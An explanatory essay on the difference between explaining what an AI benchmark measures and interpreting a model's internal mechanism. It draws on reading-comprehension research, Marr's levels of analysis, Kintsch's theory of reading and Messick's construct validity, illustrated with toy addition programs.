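# Explaining What a Benchmark Measures and Explaining How a Model Works

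## What are the two things that need explaining?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. When a system gets most of the items right, two things may need explaining. The first is what the test requires of whoever takes it and what a given score means. The second is how the system computed its answers. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, made this distinction for tests in which a machine reads a text and answers questions about it. They argued that progress in explaining systems does not by itself explain the tests.

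### Scores and what they stand for

The parts of a benchmark are easy to see in reading comprehension, where each item has a passage, a question and an accepted answer. Sugawara and colleagues describe benchmarks in which the system copies out part of the passage, chooses from a list of options or writes a free-text answer. The questions may come from experts, crowdworkers, school examinations or an automatic procedure, and most of the collections published since neural networks became dominant in the field hold more than a hundred thousand of them. A scoring rule turns the system's answers into a score, usually the percentage correct. By itself, the score describes only how one system did on one list of items.

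People usually read a benchmark score as a sign of a wider ability, such as reading comprehension or skill in arithmetic. Psychologists call this kind of ability a construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so testers infer it from performance. The ability can be much broader than the test. Sugawara and colleagues cite a definition that Burges proposed in 2013, under which a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers would answer correctly, the machine can give an answer those speakers would accept. A benchmark asks only a handful of questions about each passage, so someone has to argue that they represent all the others a reader might ask.

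Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of the quality of psychological measurement, and Sugawara and colleagues list six aspects of it. Validity is a property of the interpretation of a score more than of the test itself, so the same test can be a good measure of one ability and a poor measure of another.

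### Two programs that add

Suppose two programs take a test that consists of the 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. One is a lookup table that stores the answer to each sum. The other is an adder that uses the method children learn at school. It starts with the right-hand column, adds the digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries a 1 to the next column if the result is 10 or more, and moves left. Both programs score 100%.

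Now the tester sets sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 285. The adder computes 7 + 5 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1; then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, writes 3 and carries 1; then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Its answer, 632, is correct, and so are its answers to all the other sums of this kind. The table has no entry for any of these sums, so it returns nothing and scores 0%.

Three questions about this little episode are easy to run together.

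Anyone can work out what the test requires by reading its items, without looking at any program. Forty-five of the 100 sums come to 10 or more, so a test-taker must sometimes write a two-digit answer. But the carried 1 never has to be added to other digits, because each item has only one column. A program could therefore get full marks without being able to carry. For example, a program that adds each column separately and writes the results side by side would correctly answer 15 for 7 + 8, but would answer 51212 for 347 + 285 instead of 632. On three-digit sums, it would be right only when the units and the tens each come to less than 10, which happens in 55% of 55% of cases, or about 30%.

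| Program | 100 single-digit sums | Three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 100% | 0% |
| Column joiner | 100% | about 30% |
| Adder | 100% | 100% |

The test requires only the 100 single-digit sums. If the construct is knowledge of those sums, a score of 100% is an excellent measure of it, and the table has that ability in full. The same score is weak evidence of the ability to add whole numbers.

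**How does this program answer?** Answering this question requires reading the program's code. The table's code contains 100 stored answers, and the adder's code contains a loop and a rule for carrying. The programs may be more alike than this suggests, because the adder also needs a way to add 7 and 8, and it might well look up the answer in a stored list of the same 100 sums. The two programs could then be doing nearly the same thing on the original test, with the difference being a loop that single-digit sums barely use.

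From the score alone, one can conclude only that the program can do these 100 sums. Someone who has also read the adder's code can conclude that it will add numbers of any length that fits in memory, including numbers nobody has tried. Further testing without the code helps, and the three-digit sums did expose the table, but it does not establish whether a program can add numbers of any length. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and a table with 810,000 more entries would fit easily on a phone and match the adder on both tests.

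The same holds for AI models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways, one relying on features that carry over to new cases and the other on brittle shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of answering items correctly without the ability the test's makers meant to measure. Whether the table uses a shortcut depends on which ability they meant to measure.

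### What there is to see inside a neural network

The toy programs are easy to read because a person wrote them. Today's language models are neural networks, and nobody writes out the procedure they follow. Engineers specify how the network learns, and training produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which normally stay fixed afterward. The network combines each input with the weights through multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations, layer after layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for each input.

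A network small enough to check by hand can detect a carry. It has two units, and each receives the digits *a* and *b* with a weight of 1. One unit subtracts 9 from the total and the other subtracts 10, and both replace any negative result with 0. The output is the difference between them:

carry = max(0, *a* + *b* − 9) − max(0, *a* + *b* − 10)

For 7 + 8, the two activations are 6 and 5, so the output is 1. For 3 + 4, both activations are 0, so the output is 0. With whole digits, the output is 1 when the sum is 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

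A researcher who came across these weights inside a larger network would see only some 1s, a −9, a −10 and a −1. Working out that together they detect a carry would be an example of model interpretation, which uses a particular model's internal states or weights to explain how it computes its outputs. The researcher is looking for the mechanism, the internal computation that takes the model from input to output. Barez and colleagues describe a mechanism as the organisation of activations, of the units that represent information, or of the transformations applied to them, that together produce a particular behaviour.

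Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and establishes cause and effect by intervening on them. Suppose the larger network adds three-digit numbers, and a researcher believes it uses the output of these two units as the 1 it passes to the next column. The researcher can hold that output at 0 and run 347 + 285 again. If the belief is right, every carry disappears and the answer falls from 632 to 522. If the answer stays at 632, the network must be able to get its carries some other way, and the account is at best incomplete. In real models, a single unit often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers usually look for patterns spread across many units.

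### A safety judgement based on test results

This matters outside research because developers now decide how to release their models based partly on test results, so misreading a score can lead to a bad decision. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

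No test measures that directly. Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which people used the model to work on set scenarios and graders marked their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. The teams also ran into operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. A low mark could therefore have more than one cause. Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher mark would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Both points are about the test and what its marks mean.

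### Explainability and interpretability

The usual vocabulary makes the distinction harder to see, because in most writing on explainable AI both "explainability" and "interpretability" concern models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave a widely used definition, under which a system is interpretable to the extent that it can be explained, or set out in terms a person can understand. This makes interpreting a way of explaining, so the two words are hard to distinguish. They also complained that there was little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it.

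Eight years later there was still no agreed technical definition, according to Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They report that some authors call a model interpretable if its workings are plain from its structure, as with a small decision tree, which sorts each case by a short series of questions. For these authors, explainability is the capacity of a model, or of a simpler stand-in for it, to give an explicit description of what led to a decision, for instance as logical rules or as answers to a user's questions. Mumuni and Mumuni themselves use the two words interchangeably, which they say is common practice.

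"Interpretability" can have an even broader meaning. Barez and colleagues include a behavioural kind, which studies a model only through its inputs and outputs on a finite test set. By that definition, giving the adder its 100 sums and recording the answers counts as interpretability. But this is still a study of the adder, and none of these usages covers what anyone would need to do to answer the 100 sums.

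Sugawara and colleagues use the words differently, applying "explainability" to the task and "interpretability" to the model. Readers who know the wider literature could easily take "explainability" to mean an account of the model, so "task explanation" is a safer name. A task explanation is an account, in human terms, of what a test requires and what a score on it means. For the addition test, the explanation is that the items require the 100 single-digit sums and never a carry into an occupied column. This is true whether the test-taker is the table, the adder or a child with a pencil. An account of the adder's loop and its carrying rule is a model interpretation, and it applies only to programs that work the same way.

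## Why does knowing a model's internals not tell us what a test measures?

Sugawara and colleagues came to separate the task from the model because of a puzzle about reading tests. By the end of the 2010s, AI systems matched human scores on some of them. Researchers then found that many of the questions had shortcuts, and that systems could still answer a significant part of them with the words of each sentence in random order. It was no longer clear what the human-level scores meant. The paper deals with this in a few sentences, which are easier to judge as a list of steps:

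1. On some reading benchmarks, systems score as well as people.
2. Many questions in these benchmarks have shortcuts, so a system can answer them without comprehending the passage.
3. A human-level score on such a benchmark therefore does not prove that the system comprehends what it reads.
4. A natural diagnosis is that neural networks are opaque, and that researchers would know what the score meant if they could see how the network got its answers.
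5. But even researchers who could interpret the network's internals would be unable to explain what the benchmark measures.
6. So the benchmark needs an explanation of its own, which work on model interpretation will not supply.

The first three steps had good support at the time, and not only for reading. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) noted that the language model T5 averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 89.8% for untrained human annotators. Later models scored above the human average, but this did not settle whether they understood the sentences.

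The argument depends on step 5. If it is false, we can resolve doubts about a score by interpreting the model better, without changing the tests. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the field lacked both a thorough theory of reading comprehension to settle what the questions should ask and an established method for building a dataset and using it to analyse a model. They support step 5 itself by citing an earlier survey.

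### An appeal to earlier work

Sugawara and colleagues cite *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) for the view that interpreting a system's internals concerns only its architecture and cannot explain how the system accomplishes its task.

Gilpin and colleagues do hold that interpretability is not enough, but for a different reason. They judge an explanation by two standards. It is interpretable if a person can understand it, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate what the system will do in more situations. It is hard to meet both standards at once. Their example is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. A list of all of these would be a complete explanation, but nobody could follow it, and a summary short enough to follow easily, such as a single line, would help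 people predict very little. They therefore ask for "explainable" models, which can also summarise the reasons for their behaviour, answer questions about it and stand up to an audit.

The survey by Gilpin and colleagues is about explaining models and does not discuss what datasets measure. One kind of explanation it covers is why a particular input leads to a particular output, which the survey compares to tracing the execution of a program. Such an explanation describes how a system accomplishes a task, so the survey is poor support for denying that internals can provide one. Sugawara and colleagues make the step from explaining models to explaining tasks themselves, and citing the survey does not support it.

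Even a complete explanation of a model doesn't tell us which items are on a test. The code of the adder, the program that adds column by column and carries, is a complete explanation short enough for anyone to follow, but it doesn't show which sums the tester will set. A reader who took the code as a guide to the test would wrongly expect the test to require the carrying loop, and could correct that mistake only by looking at the items.

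A tester who fully understood the adder would not need to test it, because everyone already agrees on what a correct sum is. But someone with a full account of a language model's computations would still have to decide which of them amount to comprehending a passage, and that requires the same theory of reading that the test designers lacked. Testers also use scores to compare many systems, and nobody will have a full account of most of them.

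### What a cash register computes

The separation has an ancestor in the work of David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that a full understanding of any information-processing device covers three levels, and he took a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds, because addition fits the rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow:

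- Buying nothing costs nothing.
- The order of the goods makes no difference.
- Paying for two piles separately comes to the same as paying for everything together.
- Returning an item cancels its price.

The middle level is the representation and the algorithm. The register represents numbers as decimal digits and adds them from right to left with a carry. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may use the register's algorithm on quite different hardware, and other algorithms would produce the same bill.

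Marr thought the levels constrain each other only loosely. Six years earlier, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had counted four levels, with the extra one for components such as adders and memories, and called them "nearly independent". In both works he considered the top level the most important and the most neglected. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He also complained that AI researchers had long treated a program that carried out a task as a theory of the task, which is close to the mistake step 5 warns against.

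The parallel is limited, because Marr's levels all belong to one device and his top level covers everything that the device computes, while a test covers only its items. The column joiner, a program that adds each column separately and writes the results side by side, gets all 100 single-digit sums right. But its total for goods that cost 7, 8, 5 and 5 depends on how they are grouped, which breaks one of the shoppers' rules. If it adds the prices in two pairs, it gets 7 + 8 = 15 and 5 + 5 = 10, then correctly adds these to get 25. If it adds one price at a time, it goes from 7 to 15 and then to 110, because it writes the 1 from the tens column next to the 10 from the units column. Adding the last price then gives 115.

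A theory of the task thus rules out a program that passes the whole test. (Marr took the four rules to define addition, but a register that rolled over to zero after 999 would also obey them all.) A tester who has the theory can also see which items the test is missing, which is why Sugawara and colleagues want a theory of reading comprehension.

They cite both Linzen and Marr for the claim that the design of a task is independent of how a system implements the intended behaviour. Linzen's remark is narrower than that. Because he is concerned with which outputs a system gives for which inputs, he sets aside the number of parameters, the speed at which the model runs and the hours of computing needed to train it. The remark does not cover the algorithm, which is where comprehension and a shortcut would differ.

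Linzen comes closer to this separation in another passage, which contrasts adversarial evaluation with what he calls normative evaluation. In adversarial evaluation, a researcher usually starts from one trained model and looks for changes to an item that will make that model fail, so the items are about the model. In normative evaluation, experts write items that specify how anyone should perform the task, whichever system is tested.

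A footnote in the paper loosely matches its two gaps to plausibility and faithfulness, two terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that confusing the two is dangerous, for example when a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. The match is poor because both terms describe explanations of a model, while a theory of reading comprehension would explain the task. Such a theory would have to be right about reading, whether or not anyone found it convincing as an account of a network.

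### When the inside of a system is evidence about a test

Internals can still help show what a test measures, and step 5 does not rule this out. If a test requires an ability, no system can pass without it, except by luck. So a single system that passes without the ability proves that the test does not require it. The lookup table passes, and its internals show that it does not carry, so the test does not require carrying.

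*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI agents, describes a 2023 comparison by Raffin and colleagues of ways to control a walking robot. Controllers that learn by trial and error usually use readings from the robot's sensors. Raffin and colleagues compared them with a minimal oscillator that sends out its rhythm without using the sensors, and it was competitive on the usual benchmarks. The oscillator's design guarantees that it cannot react to sensor readings, so nobody had to interpret a neural network to know this. Its scores are good evidence that those benchmarks require little use of sensor readings.

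This kind of proof works in only one direction. Finding that a passing system uses an ability does not show that the test requires it, as with the adder's carrying loop. Researchers also can't easily be sure that a trained network lacks an ability. Cherep and colleagues draw on research on animal minds to make the point that failing to detect a capacity does not establish its absence, and a researcher searching through millions of weights has the same problem. Proofs are therefore safer when they use systems that lack the ability by design, like the oscillator.

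Even then, someone has to define the ability before the proof can begin. Gilpin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained versions of an image classifier on pictures with the name of the class printed over them. The printed name was more reliable in some training sets than in others, and some of the classifiers came to depend on it. If a classifier that depends on the name does well on a test made of captioned pictures, the test does not require recognising the objects. But a tester who wanted to know whether machines can read signs would say that this classifier has that ability, and the result would be no objection to the test.

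The ability also has to be defined independently of the test. If it is defined as whatever the test measures, every system that passes has it and no counterexample is possible. An independent definition is easy to give for carrying but much harder for reading. A program that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question clearly lacks something that readers have. But readers match words too, and without a theory of comprehension, people could argue indefinitely over whether the program's success counts against the test.

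### A requirement about the process

Sugawara and colleagues also treat the process inside a system as relevant. They single out substantive validity, the aspect of construct validity that concerns whether test-takers answer the items by the intended process. They write that ensuring it requires "the verification of the internal mechanism of comprehension". This is in tension with step 5, because they turn from the interpretability of models to the explainability of tasks but then make a fact about how models work their chief requirement for a test.

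Their practical proposals ease the tension. They recommend questions that shortcuts cannot answer and tasks that require an explanation as well as an answer. Both use the design of the test to gather evidence about the process, without inspecting any weights. But that evidence is still about how a test-taker gets its answers, which differs between kinds of test-taker.

Linzen points to such a difference in a footnote on comparisons between people and machines. The machines had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples that came from the same process as the test items, while the human annotators had only their general knowledge of the language. If the crowdworkers who wrote the items often produced a contradiction by inserting the word "not", a machine can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever that word appears. A person who has never seen the dataset has had no chance to learn this.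 The same items could then have high substantive validity for people but low validity of this kind for a network.

So part of a task explanation, such as what the items of the addition test require, is true for every test-taker. But if a high score indicates comprehension, it does so only for a certain population of test-takers, and evidence about their internals bears on whether it does. Step 5 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Internals alone cannot explain what a test measures, but an account of what its scores mean may need to include them.

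Sugawara and colleagues changed their account of what needed explaining. In the abstract of their first version, titled *Prerequisites for Explainable Machine Reading Comprehension* (April 2020), they complained that "the internal mechanics of the model" had no explanation in human terms. In the January 2021 revision, they said this of "reading comprehension by a model" instead. They had first proposed to secure substantive validity with better questions and a "white-box task". Engineers usually call a system a white box when they can see how it works inside, so the phrase suggests a test that would reveal the process of answering. In the revised abstract, they proposed shortcut-proof questions and "explanation as a part of the task design" instead.

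The original complaint is close to step 4, the diagnosis that the final paper finds inadequate. The new wording emphasizes the test's design more, although comprehension "by a model" would still have to happen inside a model.

### The same score by different routes

A test can also be completely clear while the mechanism of a system that passes it remains unknown. A tester who has studied all 100 single-digit sums cannot tell whether a program with full marks is the table, the column joiner or the adder. Cherep and colleagues borrow the term "equifinality" from the behavioural sciences for cases where different processes lead to the same outcome. They imagine two negotiators who get the same discount for a client, one by looking for shared values and the other by making threats. An evaluation that recorded only the discount would rate them equal.

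They also cite 2021 work in which Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to two settings, fully on and fully off. It matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such control can damage a physical machine. Similarly, Linzen reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, yet was likely to treat "the detective followed the suspect" as implying that the suspect followed the detective. Its sensitivity to word order varied widely with the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the part that produced its answers. Knowing the test, the architecture and the training data was therefore not enough to predict how a given copy of BERT would treat word order.

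Some attempts to check whether explanations of models are faithful assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the Model Assumption and leave its merits for later discussion. A large enough lookup table is a counterexample, because it can match an adder on every sum within a fixed range of numbers while computing the answers differently.

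However, few tests come close to covering every possible input, and well-chosen items can often tell mechanisms apart. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach the limits of their performance or lack information they need. For example, when noise corrupts the walking robots' sensor readings, the learned controllers get much worse, while the oscillator works as before.

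Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio applied the same kind of evidence to their own work on stereo vision, in which the brain judges depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the matching algorithm they had published in 1976, and also gave the best evidence that it uses something like their second algorithm, from 1979. Their theory of what stereo vision has to compute was the same for both algorithms.

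## What does a full explanation of a test contain?

A full explanation of a test contains a theory of the ability being tested and an argument that the test's items and scoring capture that ability. Designers need the theory before they can decide what to ask. Having either the theory or the argument does not supply the other. Everyone agrees on what addition is, yet the test of 100 single-digit sums leaves out carrying. A test can also have carefully checked answers and consistent scores while nobody can say what it measures. Sugawara and colleagues take their theory from the psychology of reading and their form of argument from psychometrics.

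### How people read

The theory is the construction-integration model, which the psychologist Walter Kintsch (1988) introduced in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension*. The model divides reading into two stages. In the first, construction, the reader turns the words into propositions, which are small units of meaning such as "someone robbed the bank", and calls up any knowledge associated with them, relevant or not. In the second, integration, the propositions that fit together strengthen each other and the rest fade.

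*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a sentence about money that went missing when a masked gunman robbed a bank. Construction produces two versions of the robbery, one at a financial institution and one at the side of a river. Integration then chooses between them by arithmetic. Each proposition has an activation, and each link between propositions has a strength. In every round, a proposition's new activation is the sum of the activations of everything it links to, each multiplied by the strength of the link. The model then rescales the activations to add up to 1.

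A miniature version has four propositions, which are the lost money, the masked gunman, the robbed financial bank and the robbed river bank. Each starts with an activation of 0.25. The first three link to one another and to themselves with a strength of 1, while the river bank proposition links only to itself. Its share of the activation falls to 10% after one round, less than 4% after two and about 1% after three. The model selects the right meaning without any rule about the word "bank". The simulation in *Sentence Memory* works the same way, but uses 38 elements for a text of two sentences and settles after seven rounds.

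In *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, Kintsch (2005) compares fluent reading to perception. Readers turn to deliberate problem solving only when the normal flow of comprehension breaks down.

The model distinguishes three levels at which a reader can represent a text:

- **Surface structure** is the exact words and grammar.
- **The textbase** is the set of propositions that the text expresses, with the links between them.
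- **The situation model** is the state of affairs that the text describes, which the reader builds by combining the text with prior knowledge.

Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the last of these with two sentences, in which a turtle sits on a log and a fish swims under the log. Neither sentence relates the turtle to the fish, but readers know immediately that the turtle is above the fish. A longer example is a school text about the valves of the heart. A reader could form a correct textbase, repeat the text by rote and report that it was about valves. But without a picture of how the chambers are arranged, the reader could not work out how the heart functions, and Kintsch and Rawson conclude that this reader does not really understand the text. The worry about machines with high reading scores is very similar.

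Susan Zimny, who co-wrote *Sentence Memory*, ran an experiment that separates the levels. She wrote 18 short texts about routine events, such as going to the movies, and asked people whether they had seen certain sentences in them. Some sentences came word for word from the text. Others were paraphrases, inferences the text never stated, or new sentences that fit the topic. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so the difference in recognition between original sentences and paraphrases measures memory for the surface structure. The difference between paraphrases and inferences measures the textbase, and the difference between inferences and new sentences measures the situation model. Memory for the wording was gone after 40 minutes. The textbase faded over four days without disappearing, and the situation model held steady, though Kintsch and colleagues warn that rates of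 forgetting depend on the material and the task.

Zimny's method is attractive for benchmarks because her test sentences differ in known ways, but it is hard to copy. She chose routine events because earlier research had established what people expect to happen in them. Kintsch and colleagues admit that for most texts, nobody has a clear idea of the situation model a reader will build.

The theory also has competitors. Richter and Singer (2017) still describe it as influential, but the review chapter *Three models of discourse comprehension* counts it as one of three that came to dominate the field. Researchers who use the theory also define its levels differently. Kintsch and Rawson put the overall organisation of a text's topics in the textbase, while Sugawara and colleagues put the global connections between propositions in the situation model. A question about the theme of a story could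 therefore count as a test of either level, so a designer who uses these terms has to specify which definitions they are using.

### The princess and the tower

Sugawara and colleagues define reading comprehension as creating the situation model that best explains the text and the reader's background knowledge. They sort the skills that language researchers already study into three levels. Parsing a sentence and recognising names belong to the surface structure. Working out what a pronoun refers to, or connecting two events by cause or time, belongs to the textbase. The situation model covers characters' goals and plans, the author's attitude, and connections to things outside the text, such as pictures.

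Sugawara and colleagues take a short story from MCTest, a reading benchmark, and suggest one question about it for each level. In the story, a princess climbs out of the window of a high tower and down the south wall while her mother is asleep. She wanders a good way and then goes into a forest. The last column of the table adds a way to answer each question without the intended skill.

| Level | Question and answer | What the reader should work out | A possible shortcut |
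|---|---|---|---|
| Surface structure | Who climbed out of the castle? The princess | Who performs the first action | Name the first person in the passage |
| Textbase | Where did the princess wander after escaping? The forest | Who "she" is, and that climbing out was an escape | Look for a place |
| Situation model | What would happen if her mother was not sleeping? The princess would be caught soon | That the escape depended on the mother's sleep | Pick the likeliest option for any story about an escape |

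A program can answer the textbase question without connecting several facts, although the question seems to require this because the passage never uses the word "escape". The word "where" shows that the answer is a place, and Sugawara and colleagues point out that a reader might just look for one in the passage. The only choices are the window, the tower, the wall and the forest. A program that takes the first place after the word "wandered" will answer correctly without knowing who wandered or why.

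The other two questions are not pure tests of their levels either. The passage mentions a tower but the first question mentions a castle, so answering it takes a small inference as well as grammar. The question about the mother is multiple-choice, and a program that knew many stories might choose the right option without reading the passage. Assigning a question to a level is therefore a hypothesis about what the question requires, and the designer still has to check it.

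Sugawara and colleagues thought most existing benchmarks did not test the situation model well, and they suggested several ways to do it. A designer can ask the same question about slightly different versions of a passage. If an added sentence revealed that the mother had left the window open on purpose and was only pretending to sleep, a reader who had built a situation model would no longer expect her to stop the princess. A designer can also use fiction to create situations that nobody has written about before. They cite Hector Levesque's question of whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Few people have considered this, but anyone can work it out from what they know about crocodiles and fences. A third approach is to ask which of several pictures best shows what happens in the passage.

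### Choosing questions by their content

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, also start from the psychology of reading, but they organise a test by what a reader should know after reading. They object to collecting questions that merely look difficult, and compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look hard in the gym. Question writers also tend to leave out facts that seem obvious, even when readers need them to understand the passage. A designer should instead work out what information an application needs. For example, a legal-aid program that assesses whether a client might have a case has to follow the client's account of events.

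For short stories, they propose a "template of understanding" with four kinds of question:

- **Spatial:** Where is everyone and everything over the course of the story, and where do events happen?
- **Temporal:** What happens, in what order, and how long does each state of affairs last?
- **Causal:** How do events and conditions lead to later ones?
- **Motivational:** How do the characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions?

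They fill in part of the template for a few lines about a dog called Rover, who runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs back in. A spatial answer is that Rover is in the yard from the time he runs out until he runs back inside. A temporal answer is that it is still raining at the end. The motivational answer has to explain why Rover went in rather than staying where he was, which takes several linked facts: Rover is outside, things outside tend to get rained on, running indoors will put him indoors, and most dogs prefer to stay out of the rain. A template is useful because hardly anyone would think of writing questions about most of these facts.

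Dunietz and colleagues disagree with the approach by levels. They think it makes no difference whether a fact takes no inferences or seven, as long as the application needs it. Sugawara and colleagues think the steps matter because they help to show what kind of comprehension a question requires. The template is better for finding gaps in coverage, while the levels are better for working out why a system fails. Neither is complete, and Dunietz and colleagues describe their template as a minimum, since it leaves out the message of a story and its resemblance to other stories.

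They tried the template on two stories from RACE, a benchmark based on English exams for Chinese school students. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions, asking for each piece of information in at least two ways. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored about 82% on RACE but only 37% on the new questions. Guessing would give 15% on these questions, and two human volunteers averaged 96%. When credit required correct answers to every version of a question, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the volunteers' average fell to 93%.

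These figures don't describe current models, which are far more capable. The gap between XLNet's two scores is still informative, because both tests used the same kind of story. But the question writers also filled the wrong options with words from the passage and near-copies of the right answer, so some of the drop may come from misleading options rather than the content of the questions. *CogME* (2021) later adapted the approach to video, where viewers often have to infer motives that a written story would state.

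### Six aspects of validity

Even a perfect theory of reading would leave open whether a given set of questions measures reading. For this part, Sugawara and colleagues use six aspects of construct validity from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. It can miss an important part of the ability, as the single-digit sums do if they are supposed to measure addition in general. Its scores can also depend on something irrelevant, which can make a history exam in difficult English unfairly hard for people who know the history but read poorly, or a reading test unfairly easy for people who already know the passage or can spot clues in the wording. Language models can have both of these advantages on a reading test, since they may have seen the passage in training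 and may have learned shortcuts.

**Content.** Designers have to show, usually by asking experts, that the items are relevant to the ability and represent all its important parts. Sugawara and colleagues take this to mean that a reading benchmark needs enough questions at all three levels. A thousand questions like the one about who climbed out would be relevant to reading comprehension but would not represent all its important parts.

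The **substantive** aspect concerns the process of answering. Messick requires a theory of that process and empirical evidence that test-takers use it. Such evidence can come from people thinking aloud, from their eye movements or from the time they take on each part. For example, in the second experiment in *Sentence Memory*, readers who lacked the background to understand a text's situation judged test sentences quickly from their wording and stated meaning. Experts took longer because they also used their situation models.

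Sugawara and colleagues stress this aspect most, but their table of definitions leaves out the requirement for evidence that test-takers use the process, and changes Messick's "process models of task performance" to "task performance of models". The omission matters because Messick's definition requires someone to find out how test-takers answered a question, even one that ought to require a situation model.

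**Structural.** A test should combine marks in a way that matches what is known about how the parts of the ability fit together. With a plain percentage, a reader who misses the question about the mother and one who misses the question about who climbed out both score 67%, although the two mistakes suggest quite different problems. HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on several passages, does better by asking systems to identify the supporting sentences as well as the answer.

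**Generalizability.** A score should hold for other items of the same kind, on other occasions, with other graders and in other groups of test-takers. Sugawara and colleagues add that the accepted answers must be reliable. Crowdworkers choose most of these answers by majority vote, which hides any real ambiguity in the questions.

**External.** Scores should agree with other measures of the same ability and differ from measures of other abilities. Sugawara and colleagues focus on agreement and expect a good reader to do well on other language tasks. Messick considers the differences particularly important because they help rule out other explanations. If reading scores rose and fell exactly with scores on a trivia quiz, the reading test might be measuring general knowledge.

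**Consequential.** Designers also have to consider what happens when people act on the scores. In Messick's view, a bad outcome counts against a test's validity only if a flaw in the test caused it. For example, a hospital might choose a model to summarise patients' records because of its reading score, then get wrong summaries because the test let the model score well by using shortcuts. Sugawara and colleagues define this aspect differently, asking whether the model resists deliberately misleading inputs and avoids social bias. Those are consequences of using the model more than of using the test.

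Messick wanted a compelling argument that the available evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, though he did not expect every test to have every kind of evidence. Shepard (2016) puts even more weight on use and holds that validity research should be organised around it. By that standard, a designer who says only that a benchmark measures "language understanding" has left out most of the argument.

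Sugawara and colleagues propose combining these requirements in a rubric, a scoring guide like those teachers use. It would set out which forms of comprehension a benchmark covers, assess intermediate steps as well as final answers, and include tests with misleading inputs. Users could then see where a system was strong or weak instead of getting a single percentage. Sugawara and colleagues only sketch the idea and don't provide a finished rubric for any benchmark. The sketch also doesn't explicitly include the generalizability and external aspects, which require comparisons beyond a single set of answers.

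### Twenty questions for designers

A more detailed procedure comes from Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, short for Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design. They adapted it from a method that educational testers use to plan exams. A designer first states which systems the benchmark is for, who will use the results and how. The rest of the design has five parts, which they call modules:

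- **Capability:** the abilities that the benchmark measures.
- **Content:** the pool of available items.
- **Adaptation:** the instructions, examples or extra training that a system gets before answering.
- **Assembly:** the selection of items from the pool.
- **Evidence:** the scoring of each answer and the method of combining the scores.

For each module, designers describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. They do this twice for the evidence module, once for scoring single answers and once for combining the scores. Two questions about intended use bring the worksheet to 20 questions.

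The question about where the princess wandered shows how the steps differ. A description would give the question and its answer, "the forest". A justification might be that a reader has to work out who "she" is to answer it. For support, the designer might remove the pronouns and check whether people can still answer. Without this last step, the designer could miss that people can answer without working out who "she" is.

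Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for three well-known benchmarks. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. SuperGLUE combines eight existing datasets, including BoolQ, to test general language understanding. HELM, from 2022, initially covered 15 datasets and scored models on seven qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and bias. The papers introducing these benchmarks described many design choices but justified few and supported hardly any with evidence.

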